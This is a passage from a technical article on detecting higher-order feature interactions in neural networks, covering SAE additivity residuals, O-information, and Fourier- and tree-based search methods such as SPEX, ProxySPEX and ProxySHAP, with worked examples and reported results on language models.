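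Even when a result is exact, its size has to be judged against a scale. If the network computes e^h, where h = 0.1·(x1 + x2 + x3), the three-way dividend is about 0.001, while the output ranges from 1 to 1.35. Almost any curved function has small dividends, so a non-zero value alone is weak evidence that a group matters.

### Variance beyond pairs

A regression test provides such a scale. It samples subsets of the group, fits the best model made of a constant, single-feature effects and pairwise effects, and measures the share of the output's variance that the model does not explain, which is zero for g.

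To see what remains for a three-way AND, let sᵢ be +1 when feature i is present and −1 when it is absent. Then xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, and

x1x2x3 = ⅛(1 + s1)(1 + s2)(1 + s3) = ⅛(1 + s1 + s2 + s3 + s1s2 + s1s3 + s2s3 + s1s2s3)

Under uniform masking, each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the others. The products of signs then all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Each of the seven terms after the constant contributes (1/8)² = 1/64 to the variance, for a total of 7/64. The best pairwise model includes every term except s1s2s3, so it leaves 1/7 of the variance, or about 14%, unexplained.

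Three-way parity is the single term s1s2s3. No model with effects up to pairs can explain any of it, so all the variance remains.

A strong three-way interaction can therefore leave a small remainder. The three-way AND has only one non-zero dividend, that of the whole triple, yet single-feature effects explain 3/7 of its variance and pairwise effects explain another 3/7. Larger ANDs leave more:

| Size of the AND | Left after single-feature effects | Left after pairwise effects |
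|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 14% |
| 4 | 73% | 33% |
| 5 | 84% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |

The result also depends on how often the test keeps each feature. If it keeps each one with probability p, single features and pairs leave (1 − p)³/(1 − p³) of the variance of a three-way AND unexplained. This remainder is 43% for p = 0.25 but only 2.7% for p = 0.75, so remainders from different masking rates aren't comparable.

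Testing all six features of the running example together leaves 13% of the variance unexplained for f. This shows that some of the six features interact beyond pairs, but not which ones. Tests of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} each leave 1/7 unexplained, and a test of {1, 3, 4} leaves nothing.

### SAE Additivity Residuals

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, apply the regression test to the features of sparse autoencoders. Their SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SAR_r, is the share of variance that the best model with effects up to order r leaves unexplained. SAR₁ is the share left after fitting single-feature effects, and SAR₂ is the share left after also fitting pairwise effects.

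They prove that if the test keeps each feature independently with probability p, then

SAR_r = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (mean of Δ_B)² / variance, with the sum over every set B of more than r features

Δ_B is the alternating sum for the set B from the direct test, and its mean is taken over the states of the other selected features. For the three-way AND with p = 1/2, Δ_B is 1 for the triple and the factor is (1/4)³ = 1/64. Dividing by 7/64 gives 1/7, which confirms the formula. The regression thus adds up the squared average effects of all the larger sets without computing any of them separately.

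Positive and negative effects can cancel within one set's average, but the total still includes them. In four-way parity, the alternating sum of every triple averages zero, but the alternating sum of the whole set does not, so SAR₂ is 1. An exact SAR₂ of zero therefore rules out any interaction beyond pairs among the selected features, as long as the rest of the network's activations stay fixed.

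A second theorem bounds a model's error in ranking subsets. If the model ranks two subsets in the wrong order, its error on the difference between their outputs is at least as large as the true difference. An ordering error weighted by the squared differences is therefore at most SAR_r. A model with a small residual can still misorder subsets with nearly equal outputs, but it rarely misorders those with very different outputs.

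### Tests on three language models

Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token of each prompt. They removed a feature by subtracting its contribution (its activation times its direction) from the model's activations. They left everything else in place, including the part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features reproduced the original model exactly. They then measured a number such as the difference between the model's scores for a correct and an incorrect next word.

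For each prompt they sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit the models and 128 to test them. They studied six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, giving 18 settings. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact.

Single-feature effects explained most of the variation, with median SAR₁ ranging from 1.5% to 8.2% across the settings. Adding the 120 pairwise terms still improved predictions in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the test subsets, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. When the models were used to pick the subset with the highest output, the average shortfall fell from 2.7% of the range of outputs to 0.5%.

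To check that this gain didn't come from having more coefficients, the researchers replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms. The pairwise model did better in every setting. But the random three-way terms were a weak comparison. They gave larger median ordering errors than single-feature effects alone in all 18 settings, probably because they fitted noise. The control supports the importance of pairs, but it doesn't measure how much the most important triples would add.

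Across six SAEs trained on the same layer of a smaller Gemma model, predictions of whether removing features would raise or lower the output tended to be wrong more often on prompts with a higher SAR₁. The SAE's reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these mistakes. Adding products to the decoder, as PolySAE does, therefore wouldn't necessarily make the effects on behaviour easier to predict.

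### Rotated coordinates

The interactions in a layer depend on which directions count as features, so Ma and colleagues also compared the SAE's features with random alternatives. They randomly mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total. They used eight such mixtures for each of 100 prompts per setting. The rest of the network stayed the same, so any difference in SAR₁ had to come from the choice of coordinates.

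SAE features had the lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings. The gap was largest for predicting a gendered pronoun in Mistral-7B (2.4% against 14.1%). In the same model, it almost disappeared for comparing two numbers (6.5% against 6.6%).

The SAE's advantage may partly reflect the uneven sizes of its contributions. If one of the 16 contributions produces nearly the whole effect, the output depends almost entirely on whether that feature is present, and a function of one such feature is always additive. A random mixture spreads the large contribution over many coordinates, and a nonlinear network can then produce interactions among them. Comparing SAE features with random directions whose contributions are equally uneven would show how much of the gap depends on what the SAE has learned.

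### What remains beyond pairs

In most settings, pairwise terms explained 63% to 87% of the variance that single-feature effects missed. The lowest reported share was 28%, for the number comparison in Gemma-3 4B. After the pairwise fit, about 0.9% of the total variance remained unexplained across the 18 settings.

That remainder includes fitting error as well as higher-order interactions. A pairwise model of 16 features has 137 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 256 subsets. Ma and colleagues found that the remainder kept shrinking as they used more subsets, and they warn against treating it as a precise estimate.

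A standard approximation for least squares gives the size of this error. With c coefficients and m fitting subsets, fitting error multiplies the true remainder by about 1 + c/(m − c − 1), provided that the unexplained part behaves like random noise. Dividing the measured values by this factor gives nearly the same answer each time:

| Subsets used for fitting | Measured remainder | Factor | Implied true remainder |
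|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 7.2 | 0.42% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.5 | 0.43% |
| 224 | 1.10% | 2.6 | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.2 | 0.42% |

The agreement suggests that more than half of the measured remainder was fitting error. If so, pairs recover more of the missing variance than the reported shares. For the number comparison in Gemma-3 4B, the same correction raises the share from 28% to roughly 65%.

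A true remainder of 0.42% is small, but three-way ANDs that accounted for about 3% of the variance would leave that much, because pairs explain all but a seventh of each AND's variance. Large ANDs are even easier to miss. Suppose each of 16 features adds 1 to the output, and ten of them add another 5 when all ten are present. With all 16 present the output is 21, so the ten-way interaction supplies nearly a quarter of it. But under uniform masking only one subset in 1,024 contains all ten features, so pairs fail to explain only 0.6% of the variance. There is an 88% chance that none of the 128 test subsets contains all ten.

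The main experiments also used fairly late layers, where fewer computations remain that could create interactions. For the number comparison, the medians at other layers were often much higher:

| Model | Layer | Left after single-feature effects | Left after pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 17 | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22 (main experiments) | 2.1% | 1.5% |
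| Gemma-3 4B | 29 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 32.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 (main experiments) | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27 | 21.5% | 4.6% |

These values also include fitting error, but even half of 10% would far exceed the remainder in the main experiments. For three other behaviours, SAR₁ fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. Randomly mixed coordinates showed the same fall in eight of nine, so part of the trend comes from the network rather than the SAEs.

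The size of the intervention also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues removed half of each contribution instead of all of it, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. A nonlinear function looks closer to linear over a shorter distance, so milder interventions make the same network look more additive.

These experiments used features selected by their activation and didn't test any module from an interaction graph. A researcher could apply the procedure to a module by selecting its active members. Comparing the module's remainder with those of random groups of the same size would show whether the module is unusual.

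### Steering on MMLU-Pro

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and added them in 1,024 combinations. The output was Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. They fitted the predictive models on half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

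| Model of the steering effects | Variance left | Rank fidelity | Weighted ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 64.2% | 0.5874 | 0.1444 |
| With pairs | 38.9% | 0.7790 | 0.0606 |

With 512 fitting combinations, the factor for fitting error is about 1.4, so the true remainder beyond pairs is probably closer to 28%. That is a lot of higher-order structure, but some of it may come from using accuracy as the output. A question counts as correct only when the right option has the highest score. If each direction raises that score by 1 and the option needs an increase of 3 to win, adding any two directions leaves accuracy unchanged, while adding three makes the answer correct. Accuracy then has a three-way interaction even though the score is additive.

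Results for single subjects were mixed. Pairwise terms raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, where the measured remainder grew from 77% to 93%. The best pairwise model can't explain less than the best single-feature model, so the increase in law must come from fitting error or from the particular combinations used for testing. Each subject had only 100 questions, so its accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point.

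### O-information

O-information doesn't require removing anything. It measures how a group of variables, such as the activations of several neurons, vary together across inputs. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define it in terms of entropy H, which is the uncertainty in bits about one or more variables:

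Ω = (n − 2)·H(all n variables) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all variables except Xⱼ)], with the sum over all j

A positive value means that redundancy dominates, because several variables carry the same information. A negative value means that synergy dominates, because some of the information is available only from the variables together. Fair coin flips illustrate both:

| Three variables | H of each | H of each pair | H of all three | Ω |
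|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one coin flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Two coin flips and their XOR | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The XOR, or parity, of the two coin flips is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing any one variable gives no information about any other.

Ω is always zero for two variables. For larger groups, zero can mean that redundancy and synergy cancel. For example, Ω = 0 for six variables made up of three copies of one coin flip and an independent XOR triple. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) points out that strong pairwise and three-way dependence can also cancel within the same three variables.

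A negative O-information doesn't establish a dependence beyond pairs either. In *Network information and connected correlations*, Schneidman, Still and colleagues measure such dependence directly with connected information. They find the most uncertain distribution that has the same pairwise distributions as the data, then calculate how much less uncertain the real distribution is. For XOR, the difference is one bit. For two coin flips and their AND, it is zero because the pairwise distributions determine the full distribution. Yet the O-information of those three variables is −0.19 bits, which counts as synergy.

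Synergy among a system's variables also doesn't show how the system produces it. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, gives the example of three magnetic spins that each tend to point opposite to the other two. The three pairs can't all be opposite at once, and this conflict creates a joint dependence even though the forces are purely pairwise.

### The 2022 experiment on groups of neurons

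In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to classify images of handwritten digits. Within each layer, they looked for groups of neurons whose activations, together with the correct label, had the highest or lowest O-information. They checked every group of six and built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time.

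Redundancy dominated the first layer, and synergy dominated the last. Clauw and colleagues then reset the most synergistic neurons to their initial weights and retrained them with the other neurons frozen. This reduced accuracy less than retraining neurons chosen at random or by how much information each carried about the label on its own.

The way Clauw and colleagues estimated entropy limits what these results can show about higher-order dependence. They transformed each variable to a normal distribution and used the entropy formula for jointly normal variables, which depends only on correlations between pairs. Such an estimate can't detect an XOR-like dependence, in which every pairwise correlation is zero. However, Pérez-Reche notes that the data needed to estimate higher-order dependence grows exponentially with the order, a problem this method avoids.

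The retraining test measures whether a group of neurons can relearn the task from its initial weights. A group could do this well because its members supply different information, even if their effects on the output just add up.

### Synergy and joint effects

Additive effects can produce synergy. Suppose the output is y = x1 + x2 + noise, where all three terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Each input alone gives 0.29 bits of information about y, while both together give 0.79 bits, because knowing one input makes y more informative about the other. The O-information of x1, x2 and y is therefore −0.21, although the inputs don't interact.

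Neurons can also show synergy without having a joint effect on the output, and vice versa. In the next table, the neurons h1, h2 and h3 take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and removing a neuron means setting it to −1.

| How the neurons vary | Network output | O-information of the neurons | Alternating sum for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 independent, h3 = h1h2 | h1 + h2 + h3 | −1 | 0 |
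| All three independent | h1h2h3 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, the neurons are synergistic because earlier layers make h3 depend on the other two, but the output only adds the three together. In the second row, the neurons are statistically independent, and the output depends on all three jointly. Including the output as a fourth variable would detect this joint effect, with an O-information of −2. But the first row's O-information would still be negative, at −0.19, even though its output is additive.

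*Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) applies the same alternating sum to outcomes and to log probabilities. The sum gives the Harsanyi dividend when it is taken over an outcome such as a network's output. It measures statistical dependence when it is taken over the log probability of each combination of values. This measure of dependence has opposite signs for AND and OR gates with equal noise, whereas O-information is −0.19 for both gates without noise. O-information therefore can't distinguish features that are jointly required, as in AND, from redundant ones, as in OR.

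O-information can still help choose candidates, because it uses recorded activations and needs no further runs of the network. Testing one of the groups of six neurons for a joint effect would then take 64 runs per image, one for each combination of neurons switched on or off.

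## Searching for large interactions without a pairwise graph

The tests in the previous section need a candidate group, and most candidates come from a pairwise graph. Other methods skip the graph, run the network on thousands of masked inputs and search the outputs for large interactions of any order. This is feasible only if a few coefficients describe the function well, and the number needed depends on the kind of coefficient.

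### Fourier terms and Harsanyi dividends

A sum of Harsanyi dividends is a sum of ANDs, because d(T) contributes to the output only when every member of T is present. The Fourier expansion is a sum of parities instead:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), with the sum over every set T of features

Every coefficient F(T) contributes to every output, with a plus sign if an even number of T's members are present and a minus sign if the number is odd. Each coefficient is an average over all masks:

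F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S), with the sum over every set S

Kang and colleagues give formulas for converting these coefficients into the scores of earlier sections:

d(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), with the sum over every set T that contains S

Banzhaf index of S = (−2)^|S| · F(S)

The Banzhaf index of a pair {i, j} is 4F({i, j}), four times the pair's Fourier coefficient. A graph of pairwise Banzhaf scores therefore shows only the second-order Fourier coefficients, while a Fourier search also covers higher-order ones.

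A function can have few nonzero dividends and many nonzero Fourier coefficients, or the reverse. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that an AND of k features has one dividend but 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients. For ten features, that is 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. Parity of k features has one Fourier coefficient and 2ᵏ dividends.

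Dividends are also more sensitive to noise than Fourier coefficients. Errors in the outputs partly cancel in the average that gives a Fourier coefficient, but they accumulate in the alternating sum that gives a dividend. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion for this reason. They say the algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, which searches for dividends, fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

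### How SPEX finds the coefficients

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) chooses its masks so that each calculation adds up the coefficients of many sets. Suppose a function of four features has only two non-zero coefficients, F({1, 2}) = 3 and F({2, 3, 4}) = 1, and we have to find them.

Two runs, one with no features present and one with only feature 1, give outputs of 4 and −2. A coefficient's contribution changes sign between these runs only if its set contains feature 1. The coefficients whose sets contain feature 1 therefore add up to half the difference between the outputs, which is 3, and the others add up to the average, which is 1. These two totals are called bins, and each covers eight of the 16 possible sets.

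To identify the set behind each total, the method repeats both runs with one feature switched from absent to present or the reverse. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that feature.

| Feature toggled | Outputs of the two runs | Bin of sets with feature 1 | Bin of sets without feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −2, 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −4, 2 | −3 | −1 |
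| 3 | 2, −4 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 2, −4 | 3 | −1 |

The first bin changes sign for features 1 and 2, so it holds the coefficient of {1, 2}. The other changes sign for features 2, 3 and 4. This takes eight different runs instead of 16.

Sometimes two coefficients share a bin. If the second starting run had contained features 1 and 3, one bin would have covered every set with exactly one of those two features. Both of our coefficients would fall in that bin, giving a total of 4. Toggling feature 1 would change the total to −2. Toggling can change a coefficient's sign but not its size, so the bin must hold more than one coefficient. If we already know from another grouping that F({1, 2}) = 3, we can subtract it, with the correct sign, from both totals. This leaves 1 in both cases, which is consistent with a single coefficient. SPEX repeats this process, and each subtraction may leave another bin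 with only one large coefficient.

The full method uses three random groupings of 256 bins each. Toggling 100 features one at a time would take 101 versions of every mask, including the original. SPEX instead toggles groups of features using a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code from digital communications. This takes 41 versions of every mask, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs.

The code limits the order of the interactions. Kang and colleagues set it to correct up to five errors, and each member of an interaction uses up one correction, as does each wrong sign caused by noise. Basic decoding is therefore guaranteed to recover a three-way interaction with up to two wrong signs, but a five-way interaction only if every sign is right. SPEX also tries alternative readings of the least certain signs, which can recover some interactions that basic decoding misses.

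The method also assumes that few coefficients are large. One hundred features form about 79 million sets of up to five, so each bin covers roughly 310,000 sets. If 100 large coefficients fall into bins at random, each has a 97% chance of being the only large one in its bin in at least one of the three groupings. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chance falls to 6%, leaving few bins with a single large coefficient where the method can start subtracting.

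### Reconstruction on long texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The score is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the recovered coefficients explain, measured on 10,000 random masks per input. The pairwise regression in the table fits single-feature and pairwise effects to random masks.

| Task and input length | SPEX | Pairwise regression | Best single-feature method |
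|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | Not feasible | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | Not feasible | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | Not feasible | 0.44 |

SPEX worked on inputs with more than 1,000 features, while most earlier interaction methods were limited to about 20. But on medium-length inputs, pairwise regression did almost as well, and slightly better on HotpotQA, so much of SPEX's advantage over single-feature methods may come from pairs. Triples helped on shorter HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, where adding them to the regression raised R² from 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

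The main drawback is the number of runs, which ranged from 16,128 to 43,008 depending on the length of the input. With fewer than 15 features, running every possible mask would take less compute.

One HotpotQA example contained 128 sentences, and people had marked the three needed to answer the question. SPEX ranked those three as the strongest three-way interaction. The network is unlikely to have combined them by chance, although a single example doesn't show how often SPEX finds the right group.

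### Searching for dividends by removing groups

For functions made of ANDs, a search for dividends has to find far fewer coefficients. *Learning to Understand* bases its search on group testing, which began as a way to find a few infected soldiers by testing pooled blood samples. Erginbas and colleagues developed an adaptive version, in which each result determines the next run.

In the running example, f = x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 + 0.1·x3x4, the output is 2.1 when all features are present. Removing feature 1 lowers it to 1.1, so the dividends of all sets containing feature 1 add up to 1. If feature 2 is already absent, removing feature 1 changes nothing, so those sets must also contain feature 2. The same is true of feature 3. If feature 4, 5 or 6 is absent, removing feature 1 still lowers the output by 1, so those sets contain none of these features. The dividend of {1, 2, 3} is therefore 1.

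Removing features in groups makes the search faster. Erginbas and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows at most in proportion to s·d·log(n/d), where n is the number of features, s is the number of non-zero dividends, and each of these dividends belongs to a set of at most d features. For one ten-way AND among 100 features, s·d·log₂(n/d) is about 33, and the bound on the number of runs is a constant multiple of this.

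The reasoning fails if dividends cancel. An OR of two features has dividends of 1, 1 and −1. Removing feature 1 leaves the output at 1, so the search would wrongly rule out every set that contains feature 1. Redundancy between words or image patches is common, so this is a serious limitation for neural networks. The guarantee also requires all other dividends to be exactly zero. Erginbas and colleagues tested their method in simulations on networks of digital circuits and metabolic reactions, where the terms are simple counts.

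### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by fitting a simpler model, called a proxy, to the network's outputs:

1. Run the network on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. These are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest, typically about 200.
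4. Refit those coefficients to the original outputs if this improves predictions.

The third step doesn't require running the network again. At a split on feature i, let a be a set's coefficient in the branch where i is absent and b its coefficient in the branch where i is present. The combined tree has coefficient (a + b)/2 for that set and (a − b)/2 for the same set with i added. For example, suppose a tree for x1 AND x2 splits on feature 1 first. The branch where feature 1 is absent is 0, and the branch where it is present has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for {2}. Combining them gives 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives 1, the Banzhaf index of an AND.

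Trees find an interaction easily if its subsets also matter, because a tree chooses one split at a time, each for its immediate benefit. For x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, splitting on feature 1 helps immediately, and splitting on feature 2 then helps in the branch where feature 1 is present.

*ProxySPEX* analysed 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning to check whether real interactions have this pattern. It ran SPEX on each sample until R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the k largest coefficients, it then calculated the share of subsets with one feature fewer that were also among the k largest. The average share was above 80% for every k tested. A stricter measure, the share of coefficients with all of their subsets among the k largest, was lower for larger k.

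These figures may exaggerate the pattern. A single feature automatically counts as 100% if the constant term is on the list. SPEX also supplied the coefficients, so interactions it couldn't detect couldn't count against the pattern. Finally, the measure uses Fourier coefficients rather than dividends. A three-way AND has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so it fits the pattern perfectly even though all its pairwise dividends are zero.

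### Savings in runs, and a test on attention heads

*ProxySPEX* reports reaching the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs on sentiment and image-captioning tasks. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for an image–text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, reconstruction was about 15% to 25% better than with LASSO, a regression on single features that sets weak effects to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after LASSO had levelled off.

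In another test, the researchers treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the features and the model's accuracy on 120 history questions as the output. They studied three layers at a time, for a total of 96 heads. They switched off random groups of these heads 5,000 times, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU, then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep.

On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO or the best of 5,000 random groups. This was true for early, middle and late layers and for every reported number of retained heads. The interactions therefore helped in choosing which heads to keep, although the test covered only one subject and each question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

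Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones. Some of this interaction may come from how the researchers removed heads. They scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate, so removing one head changes the effect of every other head in its layer. However, they applied the scaling to every layer, so it doesn't readily explain the increase with depth.

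### Proxy estimators for Shapley and Banzhaf scores

Thies and colleagues use a similar proxy to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the scores from the leaves of the trees. Suppose a mask reaches a leaf with value c only if features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent. The leaf then contributes

c·x1x2(1 − x3) = c·x1x2 − c·x1x2x3

so its dividends are c for {1, 2} and −c for {1, 2, 3}. Both indices give the pair c − c/2 = c/2. Adding up the leaves gives the scores for the whole model. This is much faster than calculating Fourier coefficients when the trees are deep. It also avoids listing all 161,700 triples of 100 features, because only features on the same path through a tree can have a non-zero score.

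A proxy's scores are wrong wherever it differs from the network. ProxySHAP can correct them by applying SHAP-IQ, the sampling method from an earlier section, to the differences between the network's outputs and the proxy's predictions. If the largest output is 100 and the largest difference is 5, SHAP-IQ's variance bound falls by a factor of 400. The bound is still much looser for larger interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of order k. For triples among 100 features, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs.

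In the 54-dataset benchmark described earlier, ProxySHAP's error was often orders of magnitude below that of ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few runs. Many of the tabular tests used tree-based models, which gives a tree-based proxy an advantage, but ProxySHAP also kept its lead on the neural networks.

No exact scores were available for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, so the researchers inserted and deleted features in the order given by each explanation and measured how the match changed. On 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each, ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best results for its running time. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

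Even exact pairwise averages can't separate a three-way interaction from three pairs, so a search for triples has to estimate three-way scores as well.

### Three difficult cases with 100 features

An isolated five-way parity is a single Fourier coefficient, which SPEX can find with 31,488 runs. Boosted trees struggle because splitting on any one of the five features leaves both halves with the same average. *ProxySPEX* confirms this weakness on a function made of ten isolated five-way parities. Group removal also fails, because removing two of the five features together leaves the output unchanged. A pairwise graph built from signed averages has no edges, as with three-way parity. However, squared second differences from a single context reveal all ten edges in 5,051 runs.

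The Fourier expansion is a poor choice for an AND of ten features, because its 1,024 equally large coefficients fall about four to a bin and 386 of them involve more than five features. ProxySPEX's trees also have little to learn from. Its largest budget for 100 features is about 5,300 masks, and only about five of those would contain all ten features. By chance, those five masks would also share around three irrelevant features. ProxySHAP usually makes every number of present features equally likely, so one mask in 11 contains all ten. Group removal has only one dividend to find, and a pairwise graph measured with all the other features present shows all 45 edges among the ten.

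**Many overlapping groups.** Suppose the function is the sum of 200 three-way ANDs chosen at random. The pairwise graph has about 565 edges and is almost certainly connected, so merging overlapping edges puts nearly all the features in one set. Looking for triangles is more useful because it finds the 200 real triples and about 240 false ones, few enough to test directly. The Fourier expansion has about 870 coefficients. With 256 bins per grouping, only about 10% of them would ever be alone in a bin. Using 1,024 bins would raise this to about 80% but take 126,000 runs. Group removal has only 200 dividends to find, and none cancel because they are all positive.

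| Function | Pairwise graph | SPEX | ProxySPEX | Group removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way parity | Works with squared scores | Works | Usually fails | Fails |
| Ten-way AND | Works with the other features present | Fails | Usually fails | Works |
| 200 overlapping three-way ANDs | Triangles work, merging fails | Needs more bins | Finds single features and pairs first | Works |

The table assumes exact outputs and no other interactions. In a real network, small effects everywhere would make group removal much less reliable than it appears here.

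### What a held-out score can reveal

Any method that builds a model of the outputs can be checked by predicting the outputs for new masks. A low R² shows that the list of interactions is incomplete or inaccurate. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX left 52% of the variance unexplained, so its list omits much of what the network does with those inputs. The cause could be too few runs, high-order interactions or too many interactions, and the score doesn't show which. If R² rises as the number of masks increases, too few runs were at least part of the problem.

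A model can score highly and still miss interactions. In the example of 200 overlapping ANDs, single features explain about 83% of the variance under random masking, and pairs bring the total to 96%, so a model could score 0.96 without containing any of the 200 triples. To show that higher-order terms matter, researchers have to compare the score with that of a pairwise model fitted to the same masks.

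Rare interactions affect the score even less. Missing the ten-way interaction from the previous section's example would lower R² by less than 0.01. Testing the model on the original input and on masks that remove only a few features would expose that error.

A good reconstruction can also give inaccurate dividends. The conversion multiplies Fourier coefficients by 2^|S|, so an error of 0.01 in one five-way coefficient changes the five-way dividend by 0.32. Important dividends should therefore be checked with the direct test from the previous section.

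## What happens when interactions are dense

The methods in the previous sections rely on there being few interacting pairs, few overlapping groups, or few coefficients large enough to matter. This is no longer true when interactions are dense, though how much goes wrong depends on the kind of density.

### Three kinds of density

In the mildest case, many pairs of features interact weakly. Suppose each of 100 features adds 1 to the output and each of the 4,950 pairs adds another 0.02. With every feature present, the single features supply 100 and the pairs supply 99. A regression can still measure all the pairs with somewhat more than 5,000 runs, but the graph isn't useful because it links every pair with the same weight. A threshold would either keep all the edges or remove them all, and removing them would discard about half of the output.

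Many overlapping groups are harder to handle. In the previous section, 200 random three-way ANDs produced only about 240 false triangles to test. With 2,000 ANDs among the same 100 features, the graph has about 3,500 edges and 55,000 false triangles. Merging overlapping edges fails at far fewer ANDs, once a giant component forms.

In the worst case, the variation is spread over interactions of every order. The standard example is a random function, whose output for each combination of features is an independent random number.

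### Random functions

If the outputs are independent and equally variable, all 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients have the same expected size, because each is a signed average of the same outputs. The expected share of the variance at each order is then the share of nonconstant coefficients at that order. With ten features, there are 1,023 nonconstant coefficients, including 10 for single features and 45 for pairs. Single features and pairs together should therefore account for 55/1,023 of the variance, or about 5.4%.

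| Features | Terms up to pairs | All terms except the constant | Expected share of variance up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| 6 | 21 | 63 | 33% |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 5.4% |
| 16 | 136 | 65,535 | 0.2% |

If a function's outputs are independent and each has variance σ², its pairwise interaction graph has no structure to find. The second difference for a pair of features combines four outputs, so its average square is 4σ² for every pair.

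No method can recover an arbitrary function from a small number of runs. If every output is 0 or 1, some functions that fit the earlier results give 0 for an untested mask and others give 1, so those results don't favour either prediction. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible functions, and each run rules out at most half of those that remain, so identifying the function takes all 2ⁿ runs, even for a method that chooses each mask based on earlier results.

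Every method that uses fewer runs therefore assumes something about the function. Assuming that no interaction exceeds order three still leaves 166,751 unknown coefficients for 100 features. SPEX and similar methods assume instead that only a few coefficients are large. Experiments can test whether trained networks satisfy this assumption, and one group of researchers has also tried to prove that they usually do.

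### The case that trained networks are sparse

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) give three conditions under which they say a network has few large Harsanyi dividends. Let ū(m) be the average change in output when m randomly chosen features are present instead of none.

1. **Limited order.** Every set of more than M features has a dividend of zero, for some M smaller than n.
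2. **Monotonicity.** The average ū(m) never falls as m rises.
3. **Slow decline.** For some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

The first condition reduces the number of unknowns. If A(k) is the sum of all dividends of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · q(m, k), with the sum over k from 1 to M

where q(m, k) is the probability that m randomly chosen features include k given ones. Only M totals remain, and the averages for the M + 1 largest values of m determine them all.

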